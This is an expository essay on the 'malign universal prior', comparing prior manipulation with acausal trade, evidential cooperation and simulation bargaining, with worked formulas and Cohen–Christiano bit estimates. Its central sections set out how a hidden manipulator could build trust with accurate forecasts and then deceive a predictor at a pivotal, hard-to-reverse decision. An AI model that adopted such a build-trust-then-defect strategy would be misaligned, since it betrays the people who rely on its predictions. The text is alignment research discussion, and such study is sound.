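# Manipulating the universal prior compared with acausal trade, evidential cooperation and simulation-based bargaining

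## Background: the universal prior and influence between universes that never touch

The universal prior is a rule for assigning probabilities to data before anyone has seen it. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it mathematically rigorous a few years later. The rule covers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives short programs more weight than long ones. Anyone who starts from it and updates on what they observe has, in principle, a method for forecasting the next observation in any subject.

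Some of those programs run whole universes, some of which have inhabitants. The inhabitants of one universe might therefore influence the forecasts that someone in another universe makes, even though no signal passes between the two. A civilization that noticed this could try to steer decisions in other universes, seek a bargain with the people it might have steered, or leave them alone. Most writing on these choices consists of forum posts from the last ten years, with a few academic papers on the underlying mathematics.

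### How the prior turns data into a prediction

Write the data as a string of bits, and fix a universal Turing machine U, which is an idealized computer that can run any program. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the prior probability of a string b as

$$\lambda_U(b)=\sum_{\rho\in D_{U,b}}2^{-\ell(\rho)}$$

Here ℓ(ρ) is the length of program ρ in bits. The set D contains the minimal programs that make U print something starting with b, where "minimal" means that no shorter opening segment of the program does the same. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight in the sum. The sum is roughly the chance that U prints something starting with b when U's input is chosen by coin flips. A string gets a higher probability if it has a short program or many programs.

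To predict, divide. After seeing x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is

$$\lambda_U(x1\mid x)=\frac{\lambda_U(x1)}{\lambda_U(x)}$$

In effect, every program whose output contradicts the data drops out, and the rest keep their relative weights. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one, but Neth describes a rescaling that fixes this. Anyone or anything that predicts this way is called an inductor.

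Suppose a 500-bit program and a 510-bit program have both printed everything the inductor has seen so far. The shorter one starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. If the two disagree about the next bit, and all other programs have negligible weight, the inductor gives the shorter program's prediction a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If the longer program turns out to be right, the shorter one's probability drops to zero.

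Most evidence is gentler than that. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows that the same family of priors can take the form of a weighted pool of predictors, each of which issues probabilities instead of flat zeros and ones. After every observation the inductor multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability which that predictor had given to what happened, and then rescales. If the starting weights halve with each bit of length, the posterior odds between predictors A and B after data x are

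$$\frac{w(A\mid x)}{w(B\mid x)}=2^{\ell(B)-\ell(A)}\times\frac{P_A(x)}{P_B(x)}$$

Suppose program A is ten bits shorter than program B, so it starts with 1,024 times B's weight. A treats every binary observation as a fair coin flip, while B predicts each one correctly with certainty. Each observation then doubles B's weight relative to A's, so the two are equal after ten observations and B leads by 1,024 to 1 after twenty. One bit of predictive advantage offsets one bit of extra length, and nearly every dispute about influence through the prior is about how these two quantities compare.

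The count depends on the machine. Neth points out that a string of all zeros is simpler than ten zeros followed by ones on a "natural" machine, but more complex on a "gruesome" one, so two inductors can make opposite forecasts from the same long run of zeros. Their forecasts converge given enough data, but Sterkenburg stresses that changing the machine can shift the probability of any one string by any factor. A universe with a short program on one inductor's machine may have a very long one on another's, and a civilization inside it would then have more influence on the first inductor than on the second.

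The universal prior also cannot be computed. Sterkenburg gives a streamlined version of Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument that shows why. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, but the predictor never learns it. So no computable predictor learns every computable pattern. The universal prior does learn them all in the long run, so it cannot be computable. A real inductor would have to use an approximation, and Neth shows that different computable approximations do not always converge with one another, however much data they get.

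### Universes inside short programs

The universal prior gives less weight to longer programs, but a program's running time doesn't affect its weight. A hundred-bit program that runs for longer than the age of the universe before printing anything has the same weight as one that finishes at once. The prior can therefore include programs that simulate whole universes, however long they take to run.

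In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the standard exposition of the argument, Mark Xu (2020) asks which program best predicts what a certain person will type next. One candidate simulates the person and the room, another simulates the Earth, and a third simulates the entire universe from its beginning and then reads off the typing. An exact description of the room takes an enormous number of bits, whereas the laws and starting conditions of a universe may be brief. However, the third program also needs bits to locate one keyboard in all of space and time. The intended model is whichever program predicts the data by describing the inductor's own world, with no outside civilization involved.

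Xu's fourth candidate simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have their own reasons to simulate this one, and prints what their simulation shows. This indirect method beats the other candidates if that universe is simple enough and its inhabitants do the hard work of finding the right keyboard.

Xu estimates how simple an inhabited universe can be using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Programmers competing to write the shortest version have got it down to between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu starts from 6 bytes, adds 8 for a starting pattern that could eventually produce intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads bits out, and arrives at about 16, with 10 to 1,000 as a reasonable range. The 8 bytes are the weakest part of the estimate, because Xu supports them with a ten-cell pattern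 that grows forever and a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself in a related game, and both are far from a civilization. Even if the estimate is far off, an inhabited universe could still be simple. Evolution is a simple regularity that probably occurs in many lawful universes, and the universal prior doesn't penalize long running times, so a program has unlimited time for it to occur. Beings with goals tend to spread, so they are likely to control more of such a universe over time.

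The rule that reads bits out is called the output channel. In the Game of Life, it might report one particular cell at fixed intervals, or whether the total number of live cells is odd or even. Xu also gives the example of a program in the prior that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. Whoever controls the iron can choose what that program prints. This channel takes so many bits to describe that its program has almost no weight, but inhabitants who understood their own physics could work out which channels have short descriptions and influence those.

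In a 2016 blog post, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some short programs simulate universes whose inhabitants have goals, and that some of these inhabitants will discover that their physics is simple and infer that their behaviour is part of the universal prior. They can then look for inductors in other universes who face a pivotal decision, meaning a high-stakes decision that is hard to reverse and depends on a prediction. They send accurate forecasts of the inductor's data through their output channel to keep their program's weight up, then send a false forecast at the chosen moment. A civilization that attempts this is a manipulator, and a prior open to such attempts is usually called malign.

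As Xu explains, a program that predicts well and then gives deliberately false predictions need not be longer than one that only predicts well. The program specifies physics, a starting state and an output channel. The inhabitants of the universe it simulates come up with the plan to deceive, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length. This does not settle whether the whole program is shorter than the intended model.

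Nothing crosses between the universes. A program's output is a mathematical fact. When the program runs a universe, its output depends on what the inhabitants choose, and an inductor who uses the universal prior draws on that output along with those of all other programs.

The argument remains disputed. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) objects that the manipulators live inside computable universes, so they cannot simulate anyone who uses the true, uncomputable prior, even if they can influence that prior. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but they could not influence the approximation, because a practical method would favour fast programs and a program that simulates a whole universe before printing anything is extremely slow. A commenter replied that steering a process takes much less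 than reproducing it, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will win its trust without building a second government. That is a fair answer to the point about simulation, but it does little to answer the point about speed, and the argument looks considerably stronger against the ideal prior than against anything a real inductor would run.

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came partly to accept the argument. Wyeth had assumed that a correct prior could not be open to attack, but changed that view because the universal prior does not favor data from the sensors of a thinking thing over data from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The intended model therefore needs extra bits to specify that its data come from a predictor's sensors. A civilization interested only in decision-makers has already narrowed the possibilities,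 so it does not need most of those bits. Wyeth still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the case depends little on the universal prior and that a more general argument can replace this part of it.

### Three ways to decide

A civilization weighing what to do about distant inductors needs some view of what its own choice can bring about, and decision theories disagree on exactly that. A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy separates them. Two players sit in sealed rooms, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. A lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other player with nothing. The players have almost identical minds, so whatever one of them does, the other does the same with probability 0.95.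 (The numbers here are illustrative.)

Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. A player can't control the other player's choice, so a causal reasoner treats it as fixed. If the copy cooperates, defecting yields 5 instead of 3; if the copy defects, defecting yields 1 instead of 0. Defecting is better in both cases, so two causal reasoners will almost certainly get 1 each.

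Evidential decision theory recommends the act one would be most glad to learn one had chosen. Cooperating is strong evidence that the copy cooperates too, so its expected payoff is 0.95 × 3 = 2.85. Defecting has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2. The evidential reasoner therefore cooperates, and with these payoffs would do so whenever the chance of a match exceeded 5/7. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what would happen if one did it, while evidential decision theory uses what is probably true given that one does it. Melissa Fusco, in a reply to a dilemma for the causal theory, calls these two kinds of supposition subjunctive and evidential.

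Updateless decision theory evaluates whole policies, meaning plans for what to do under each possible observation, from the standpoint of someone who has not yet observed anything. It also treats a choice as the result of a calculation that comes out the same wherever it takes place. *Notes on can you control the past* gives the example of one mind in two bodies ten light-years apart, which both move the same way when it acts. In the sealed rooms this theory agrees with the evidential one, but the two can disagree once a player has information. Suppose a coin decides who moves first, and the second player sees the first player's move. An evidential reasoner who moves second already knows what the copy did, learns nothing more about it from its own choice, and defects. The first player expects this and defects as well, so each gets 1. An updateless reasoner asks which shared policy does best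 before the coin lands. "Cooperate if first, and return cooperation if second" gives both players 3, while "cooperate if first, defect if second" averages 2.5, so the updateless player returns cooperation even after seeing it. This matters between universes because a civilization may well have worked out what its partner does before deciding whether to keep its own side of a bargain.

### The options

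Manipulation means steering an inductor's predictions from inside one of the prior's programs. In acausal trade, parties who cannot communicate each do what the other wants, because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) means benefiting distant agents because one's own choice is evidence that similar agents make the same choice. In simulation-based bargaining, a civilization runs simulations of an agent and rewards it there, so that the agent, unsure whether it is simulated, does what the civilization wants. Non-interference is a policy of not steering inductors in other universes, whether because of an agreement, a norm or indifference.

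These options depend on decision theory to different degrees. ECL and pure acausal trade make sense only to an agent that counts evidential or updateless connections as reasons to act. An agent facing a simulated reward can respond on ordinary causal grounds, because if it is in the simulation, its behaviour causes the payment. Manipulation also makes sense to a causal reasoner if it believes that some inductor is running the program it lives in, since its acts then help cause what that program prints. If it believes that nobody is running its universe, its choice is connected to the inductor only because the same calculation has the same result wherever it occurs, and causal decision theory gives that connection no value. Leaving others alone out of indifference requires no particular decision theory, but an agreement to leave them alone is a trade and depends on the same assumptions as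 other trades.

Which of the five would a sophisticated civilization prefer if all were available? If it acted on that preference, what would an inductor predict just before a pivotal decision?

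## Manipulating the prior: the steps, the price and the return

Of the five options, manipulation depends least on anyone else, so the other four have to improve on the resources it takes and its likely return. The fullest account of how a civilization might do it is a story that Paul Christiano wrote in 2021 in reply to the researcher Michael Cohen. Cohen had argued that the inhabitants of a program could not carry out the plan in Christiano's 2016 post. Christiano thought his post was unclear, so he retold the plan from the manipulators' point of view, making them humanity's distant descendants.

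### The procedure

The civilization in the story has existed for a very long time, spread through its universe and worked out its physics completely. It discovers that a Turing machine with only 22 internal states would generate everything it sees. It has also simulated astronomical numbers of other civilizations and studied their intellectual histories, so it knows that perhaps one in a million of them defines a universal prior with Turing machines. Its own thinkers find nothing especially natural about such machines. The fact that its universe has a very short description in a notation some distant computer scientists happen to use therefore slightly suggests that the universe is an entry in their prior. Christiano treats this as only a clue, since other simple structures could give rise to the same physics.

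The civilization sets aside a tiny share of its resources, which in the story still amounts to a billion billion years of work, and surveys the inductors that favour its universe to learn who uses them, what decisions depend on them, how each one defines its prior, and how the predictions connect to sensors. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that suits a given civilization, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to be worth influencing. A manipulator that ignores everything else can therefore put 10⁹ to 10¹² times as much probability on the data it cares about, a gain of 30 to 40 bits. This is possible even though no predictor beats the universal prior across all possible strings, because the manipulator loses nothing by predicting badly in universes where nobody is making a decision.

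The inhabitants next have to choose how to influence the output. They can't see which rule, if any, reads bits out of their universe, and most conceivable rules are useless to them because they started printing long before anyone was around. So they look for rules that have printed nothing yet, either because they start extremely late or because they wait for an event that never occurs naturally. They then act on many such rules at once by running extreme high-energy experiments, building megastructures, controlling a field at one special point, or making vast numbers of cameras. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that in the Game of Life they would take over the area around the cells that were alive at the start, since a short program can pick those out. A rule's weight falls so fast with the length of its program that a few small regions might carry most of the available influence,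 which leaves the rest of the universe free for other purposes.

A late start makes the program longer, because it has to specify when to begin reading. Abram Demski raised this problem, and *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* lists it among the obstacles. But the program could specify a late start briefly, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. It could also wait for a short trigger pattern that is unlikely to occur by chance, which would let the inhabitants think for as long as they liked. The intended model also has to specify a starting time, the moment when somebody switched on the inductor's camera.

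The civilization must then decide which data to imitate. In Christiano's description it samples civilizations at random, finds the data their inductors receive, and reweights. In symbols, it imitates data stream s with probability

$$q(s)\propto f(s)\,w(s)\,v(s)$$

where f(s) is how often the stream turns up among inductors, w(s) is the weight that the inductor's version of the prior gives to the civilization's universe, and v(s) is how much the civilization would gain by corrupting the prediction. If simulating all those inductors is too expensive, working out q becomes a scientific project lasting billions of years.

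Christiano's 2016 post contains the reason for expecting this to work. Across all the places where someone bases a pivotal decision on the prior, weighted in the same way, q is by construction the correct distribution of data. No other distribution r can have a better average score:

$$\sum_s q(s)\log_2 q(s)\ \ge\ \sum_s q(s)\log_2 r(s)$$

On average, then, a program that prints samples from q gains weight relative to its competitors as the data come in, though it can lose relative weight with any particular inductor.

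After that, the civilization keeps sending accurate forecasts until the pivotal decision, and then sends a false one. Christiano doubts that an inductor's users can outlast the manipulators by collecting more data first, because waiting is probably less of a burden for the manipulators than collecting data is for the users, and someone will still have to make the decision eventually. Small repeated decisions are safer because each harmful forecast reduces the manipulator's weight.

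### What it costs

Part of what the civilization gives up is computation it could have used for things it values at home. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that the survey takes a nearly fixed amount of computation, which a civilization can spread over a great many universes. This argument is weaker if an inductor's decisions depend on the fine detail of its history, because the civilization would then need a separate, very precise simulation for each target.

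The civilization can also use fewer resources on average by manipulating the prior only some of the time. In the version of the prior that Cohen and Christiano discuss, a program draws on random bits as it runs, so one program has many possible histories and its weight is divided among them. If the inhabitants use a random draw to manipulate with probability 1%, only 1% of the program's weight goes to histories in which they act. This is a loss of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, which Christiano rounds to 7. In the other 99%, they use all their resources for their own affairs.

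What they lose in influence depends on how far ahead they were. Let R be the manipulators' weight relative to the intended model's if they always act, and p the probability that they do act. With no other competitors, their share of the posterior is

$$\frac{pR}{1+pR}$$

Christiano's example has R = 1,000 and halves p. The last three rows below extend it with the same formula.

| Probability of acting | Odds against the intended model | Share of the posterior |
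|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 500 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1% | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 1 | 50.0% |

A civilization that acts 1% of the time pays about 1% of the expected price and keeps about 91% of the posterior.

Cohen didn't believe that randomizing gives manipulators a discount. Someone who won't pay $100 for a pair of shoes can buy them with probability 1% for an expected $1, but then gets the shoes only 1% of the time. Christiano replied that the inductor's prediction is a ratio of weights, so influence isn't proportional to weight. Cohen's objection holds when the manipulators are far behind, and Christiano's reply holds when they are far ahead. If they start 1,000 to 1 behind, always acting gives them 0.1% of the posterior and acting 1% of the time gives them 0.001%, as with the shoes. Randomizing therefore lets a civilization that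 already dominates manipulate the prior with few resources on average, but doesn't help one reach that position. Someone who grants that manipulators are X bits simpler than the intended model but thinks they won't bother still has to explain why not, when acting in a fraction 2⁻ˣ of histories would win them half the posterior. The discount shrinks if rivals of similar weight compete to influence the same decision, in which case Christiano expects them to bargain.

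### Whether the inhabitants can find the channel

Cohen's main objection is that the inhabitants have no idea what affects their program's output. Cohen pictures a machine that computes the universe on work tapes and writes its output on a separate tape that it never reads. The output leaves no trace in the universe, so no experiment could reveal it. For every machine that writes a 1 in some circumstance, an equally simple machine writes a 0 instead.

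Suppose the inhabitants know everything except 80 output instructions, each of which might write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That leaves 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which intelligence can't reduce. Building a beacon assumes that whatever is conspicuous in their physics also matters to the output, and Cohen sees no reason why it should.

According to Cohen, the inhabitants can infer only that, if they exist because somebody is running their program to predict data, its output must have matched the data so far. The sensible response would be to carry on as normal, since a false forecast would lead the inductor to discard the program and end their world. Christiano answered that nobody is running all these programs. The inductor he has in mind reasons about the prior in the abstract, so a false forecast would not end any simulation.

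Christiano replies that the intended model has the same problem with its output channel. To predict a camera, a program must simulate a universe and then read magnetized spots on one hard disk as it moves through space. None of the simple output instructions in Cohen's example does anything like that, so the program needs a lot of extra code. The uncertainty about 0 and 1 halves the weight of both sides, so it cancels out. The comparison is then between a camera whose makers never thought about output rules and whatever a very advanced civilization can make easiest to read. For the sake of argument, Christiano supposes that 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of all rules read a given camera and 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ read the highest-energy events in the universe, which would put the manipulators 400 bits ahead. The figures are invented, but the reasoning is sound. A manipulator can copy its message into many places and formats, and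 each copy adds to the weight of the programs that print it. Christiano thinks manipulators have one real but small disadvantage, because they act late in the history of a universe already full of interesting things that a rule might read instead.

Wrong guesses don't backfire either, because no program matches all the earlier data and then reverses only the bit that matters. Suppose the civilization writes each 1 as a photon of one frequency and each 0 as a photon of another. A program that decodes the frequencies the other way round inverts the entire message, so it contradicts the inductor's data at the first bit and drops out long before the pivotal decision.

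Cohen conceded that total ignorance was too strong a description, because inhabitants who write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere make it more likely that their program's output contains that string. He still expected their control to be very imprecise.

By then the argument had moved to a different competitor, a hypothetical short program with no civilization in it that samples from the universal prior on the condition that the data matter to somebody's decision. It would gain the same advantage as the manipulators from ignoring unimportant data, and it would never deviate. Cohen estimated how many bits each route requires and gave a range for where the estimate might settle after an hour's thought.

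| Ingredient | Cohen's estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A civilization with goals emerges | 18 | 10–50 |
| Its program has printed nothing yet | 18 | 10–30 |
| It guesses a controllable output correctly | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| It decides to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| It decides to deviate | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for manipulation** | **96, later 81** | |
| **Direct program** | **30** | 18–100 |

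The 5 bits for deviating reflect Cohen's view that 31 out of 32 civilizations that try to influence their output do so only to keep their world running. On the revised figures, the direct program is 51 bits shorter, so it has about 2 × 10¹⁵ times the manipulators' weight and their influence is negligible. The ranges are too wide to support much confidence in that, because the low ends for manipulation add up to 44 bits after the revision, while the range for the direct program goes up to 100.

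Cohen lowered the 40 to 25 because of a further suggestion from Christiano. If a program can search many possible worlds for important data, a similar program can search them for patterns deliberately made easy to find. That single search would replace the first three rows of the table. Cohen agreed that the saving would be significant, and tentatively put the two kinds of search within 8 to 15 bits of each other. If both took the same number of bits, the manipulators would trail by only the last two rows, which total 20 bits, or about a million to one. Christiano found that figure surprisingly pessimistic about how many civilizations would try, though "not totally indefensible". He also thinks that a program which finds deliberate signals needs few of the 15 bits, since the signals come from civilizations that have already decided to send them. That would leave a gap of about 5 bits, so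 a difference of 8 to 15 bits between the searches could put either side ahead.

They also disagreed about whether the direct program could be so short. It has to contain a description of the prior, and Christiano argued in 2016 that specifying a programming language within itself usually takes far more bits than specifying a simple universe. Cohen thinks evolved life has a similar overhead, because it can arise only in a universe that supports general computation. Neither has backed this up with a calculation. Christiano's comparison with the camera largely resolves the worry about hidden channels, but the direct program remains a serious competitor. If it is short enough, manipulation fails even when the intended model is far too long to compete.

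### Forecasting an inductor that no program can run

The procedure starts with a survey, and nostalgebraist objects that nobody inside a computable program can simulate a user of the true prior. The manipulators could instead study someone who uses a computable approximation, but they can influence that person only if the approximation runs their own universe as one of its programs. That copy of their universe contains the same simulation, which contains another copy, and so on. Every level also has to simulate irrelevant galaxies and competing programs, so each copy runs far behind the one above it. By the time the manipulators see the inductor read their output, the event is in their own distant past and they can't change it.

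Treating the approximation as perfect may also be unsafe. nostalgebraist compares the problem to modeling air flow past a wing. A very thin layer of air at the surface behaves quite differently from the rest, and a model that omits it gets the large-scale forces wrong. Each simulated civilization would rely on a rougher approximation than the civilization above it, and nobody has worked out what that series leads to.

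Two more examples support the reply that steering a predictor is easier than reproducing it. A chess program can't endlessly model its opponent's model of it, yet it plays well even if it treats all deeper moves as random. Another commenter imagined several people who each know different facts about a pyramid. Without modelling anyone's mind, a good geometer can tell which of them could work out its volume. A civilization might likewise reason about which universes are common and what their inhabitants would want to predict, and so reach conclusions sooner than any simulation would.

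nostalgebraist had partly anticipated this. It is easy to guess that someone who has used a channel once will use it again, but much harder to decide what an inductor should believe about a world whose distant future the manipulators have to forecast. General knowledge of inductors also falls short of what the procedure requires, because a manipulator has to match actual data. As an illustration, suppose it gives each of a million camera bits a probability of 0.999 while the intended model predicts every one with certainty. It loses about 1,440 bits, far more than any quantity in Cohen's table. It could avoid the loss by simulating the inductor's world exactly, but only where events there don't depend on earlier predictions from the prior, which it can't compute.

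Some commenters tried to use a reflective oracle to make the loop consistent. A reflective oracle is a mathematical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it, and answers randomly when a definite answer would contradict itself. One commenter argued that any message would then be noise, because if a civilization sees its own future output and does the opposite, the only consistent answer is a coin flip. Another replied that if only two of 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages are consistent, the inductor still gains 99 bits of information. Both agreed that the question needs a formal model, which neither had.

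There is a better answer to the separate objection that practical inductors would exclude slow programs. Physicists judge a theory by how simple it is, even when nobody could compute its consequences exactly. An inductor that reasons about the prior in the same way can take a slow universe seriously without running it.

### A plan that needs no partner

Manipulation doesn't require anyone's consent, and the manipulator owes nothing in return. The manipulator needs a good model of the inductor, but an ideal inductor needs no model of the manipulator, because the prior already includes every program. An inductor that reasons in the abstract must work out roughly what manipulating civilizations would do, which *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* counts as an extra condition for the plan to work. Even then, the inductor's users don't have to trust the civilization, want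 anything from it or expect it to keep a promise.

The civilization in Christiano's story never finds out whether any of its channels worked, and goes on controlling them indefinitely. It therefore can't correct a mistaken guess about the output rule or recognize when a plan has failed and abandon it. Its only reasons for continuing are its own models and how much it cares about places it will never observe. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggests that caring this much about them may be a philosophical mistake.

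Christiano was more confident in the argument about bits than in the argument that civilizations would have a motive to manipulate the prior. He conceded that manipulation gets little or no weight if too few civilizations see a reason to attempt it. The case for a motive is strongest when the inductor's users simulate the early history of civilizations to see which ones commit to manipulation. A young civilization that might be inside such a simulation has an ordinary causal reason to commit, because the users will base their estimate of the prior on what they see it do.

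## Acausal trade: what the parties must know, promise and keep

A civilization in an acausal trade gives something in return for what it gets, while a manipulator takes influence over a decision and gives nothing back. The civilization will never see the universe that contains its trading partner and what the partner gives in return. LessWrong's *Acausal trade*, a wiki article that Joshua Fox started in 2012, points out that neither side needs direct evidence that the other exists. The two sides don't have to think alike or want the same things, unlike the near-copies in a prisoner's dilemma. Since they can't rely on reputation, retaliation or a court, each keeps its side of the trade because it expects the other to have predicted whether it would.

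### From a survey to a bargain

A civilization first has to infer which other agents might exist. It can estimate which universes are common, which of them produce agents, and what those agents tend to want. A manipulator's survey of distant inductors would supply much of this information. The wiki article argues more generally that partners are likely to exist, because intelligence helps with almost any goal and so agents in many places will become more intelligent. This argument is little help in predicting what any particular agent would do.

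The civilization then looks for goods that it can make with few resources and that the other side values highly. This works only if the other side cares about things it will never observe. According to the wiki article, people often care about such things, including strangers in distant countries and the suffering of people long dead, and they can be upset by news that someone destroyed an ancient artifact even if other reports suggest the artifact never existed. A civilization that cares only about its own universe has no reason to trade. A very weak civilization may be unable to offer enough to make the trade worthwhile for a stronger one.

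The two sides must next reach the same terms by reasoning separately. Finally, each acts on a policy of doing its part if the other does, and the other must be able to predict that policy.

The wiki article sketches a trade between an agent that values time and an agent that values space, each of which may be in a universe rich in the wrong resource. To illustrate the gains with invented numbers, suppose civilization A wants long calculations, but its universe has plenty of space and little time. Civilization B wants large crystals, but its universe has plenty of time and little space. Each has 100 units of resources. One unit makes either 1 calculation or 4 crystals in A's universe, and either 3 calculations or 1 crystal in B's. Each civilization values only its favorite product, regardless of which universe it is in.

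Working alone, A gets 100 calculations and B gets 100 crystals. If each spends everything on the other's product, B's universe contains 300 calculations and A's contains 400 crystals. More generally, if A spends a units on crystals and B spends b units on calculations, their gains over working alone are

$$g_A=3b-a,\qquad g_B=4a-b$$

A civilization that treats the other's choice as fixed should spend nothing on the other's product, because each unit it spends lowers its own total by 1. Two civilizations that reason this way stay at 100 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with different goods on the two sides.

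### Predicting a policy

Knowing that B wants crystals tells A what to offer. To decide whether to offer it, A must also know what B would do if A performed and what B would do if A didn't. In the full exchange A gives up 100 calculations and may receive 300, so it should perform only if

$$P(\text{B performs}\mid\text{A performs})-P(\text{B performs}\mid\text{A does not})>\tfrac13$$

The threshold for B is 1/4. These probabilities include the chance that the partner doesn't exist. If A thinks B has a 50% chance of existing, an existing B must be at least 67 percentage points more likely to perform when A does than when A doesn't.

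Generosity doesn't help B here. Suppose B would make the calculations with probability 95% if A makes crystals and 90% if A doesn't. A would then give up 100 to gain 15 expected calculations, so it should keep its resources. AI alignment researcher Nate Soares gives a starker example, in which the partner is a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. An agent with a good decision theory defects against the rock, because the rock does the same thing either way. To get crystals from A, B has to be willing to withhold the calculations if A makes none.

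The wiki article suggests that a civilization with several possible partners should weight its favors by the probability that each partner exists. If returns are constant, as in the example, A would do better to serve the partner with the best expected return first. Spreading favors makes sense if each extra crystal is worth less to B than the last.

If A plans to agree to all this and back out at the last moment, a partner that predicts A well will predict that too. A also never watches B deliver, so there is no moment when it can safely stop cooperating. However, A can work out what B does by calculation, and an evidential reasoner that had done so would keep the 100 units, just as it would defect when moving second against a copy. To remain a reliable partner after it has finished studying B, A therefore has to be updateless or to have bound itself in advance.

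Mutual prediction also threatens to go on forever, with A simulating B, who is simulating A, and so on. *Acausal normalcy* offers a way out, which is for each side to reason about the other with arguments or formal proofs. One method uses a result called Payor's lemma. Let E be the statement that both civilizations perform, and let □ mean "there is a proof that". Each adopts the rule of performing if it can prove that E is true if E is provable. The lemma says

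$$\text{if }\ \vdash\Box(\Box E\to E)\to E,\ \text{ then }\ \vdash E$$

where ⊢ marks something that the shared system of logic proves. The reasoning is short. Suppose E is provable. Then "if E is provable, E is true" is also provable, because it follows from E. Both rules now tell their owners to perform, so E is true. That argument is itself a proof that if E is provable, E is true, which is what both rules require. Both civilizations can find it, so both perform, and nobody has simulated anybody. If B's rule is never to perform, A can't find such a proof unless the logic is inconsistent, so B can't exploit A.

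However, each side must know the other's rule well enough to prove things about it, and that much is hard to infer about a civilization from the physics of its universe.

### Predictors with a Solomonoff-type prior

Civilizations that don't know each other's rules would have to learn them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that start from a Solomonoff-type prior and try to predict one another. An agent that plans with the universal prior is harder to compute than anything the prior covers, so neither agent's hypotheses include a universe with two such agents. The usual theory therefore can't guarantee that either agent will learn to predict the other.

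The paper's solution is a larger set of programs that can consult an oracle. The oracle answers questions such as "is the probability that the next bit is 1 greater than 0.7?", where the probability comes from a weighted mixture of all the programs that can consult the oracle. This definition is circular, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle exists. It may answer at random only when the true probability exactly equals the number in the question. An agent that predicts with this mixture gives some weight to the universe it lives in, including the other agents there, and its predictions converge on the truth. Earlier work used reflective oracles to solve the same problem for agents that treat themselves as separate from their surroundings. Meulemans and colleagues extend the solution to agents that see themselves as part of the universe they predict, but these agents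 all interact within a single universe.

Such an agent predicts its own actions and updates on them, so its decision to cooperate can be evidence that its partner will cooperate too. A Solomonoff-type prior supports this inference, because a universe with two copies of one agent takes roughly half as many bits to describe as a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. The paper proves that under this prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its surroundings.

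One example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents care only about the current round. Mutual cooperation pays each of them 2, mutual defection pays 1, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The players are in fact identical but don't know it. Each gives probability α to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the prior. Let m_k be the probability that a policy drawn this way would defect in all of the first k rounds if its opponent did the same. The agents defect until the first k at which

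$$\alpha>\frac{m_k}{1+m_k}$$

and cooperate forever after. With these payoffs, that is when each becomes more than 50% confident that it faces a copy. If α is 0.3, for instance, they switch once m_k drops below about 0.43. If it never drops that far, they defect forever.

The general theorems concern infinitely repeated games in which every agent sees every move and knows its own payoffs. If each agent's prior gives some weight to the true universe, the agents eventually respond optimally to nearly correct predictions. If they also share the same prior, their behavior comes close to an equilibrium that is stable given how similar the agents really are. Neither theorem guarantees cooperation, though cooperation between copies can be an equilibrium of this kind. Such cooperation is never a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in which each player's choice is best with the others' choices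 held fixed.

The guarantees are much weaker when agents have private observations and are unsure of their rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies can then be an equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that any change in its behavior would be catastrophic, so it never changes and never finds out that it was wrong.

This gives only limited support to trade between universes. The agents in the example learned that they were alike by watching each other make the same moves, but civilizations in separate universes have no record of each other's moves. The cooperation also depends on similarity, so it is closer to evidential cooperation in large worlds than to a bargain between strangers. No real civilization has the oracle, either. The result does show that mutual prediction among such reasoners need not be incoherent.

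### Many bargains and no way to talk

Even perfect predictors have to choose among the bargains that would benefit them both. A and B in the example have infinitely many such bargains, and several rules for dividing the gains look reasonable.

| Rule | A's units spent on crystals | B's units spent on calculations | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes all the gains | 25 | 100 | 275 | 0 |
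| Equal gains | 80 | 100 | 220 | 220 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 93.75 | 100 | 206.25 | 275 |
| Nash | 100 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| B takes all the gains | 100 | 33.3 | 0 | 366.7 |

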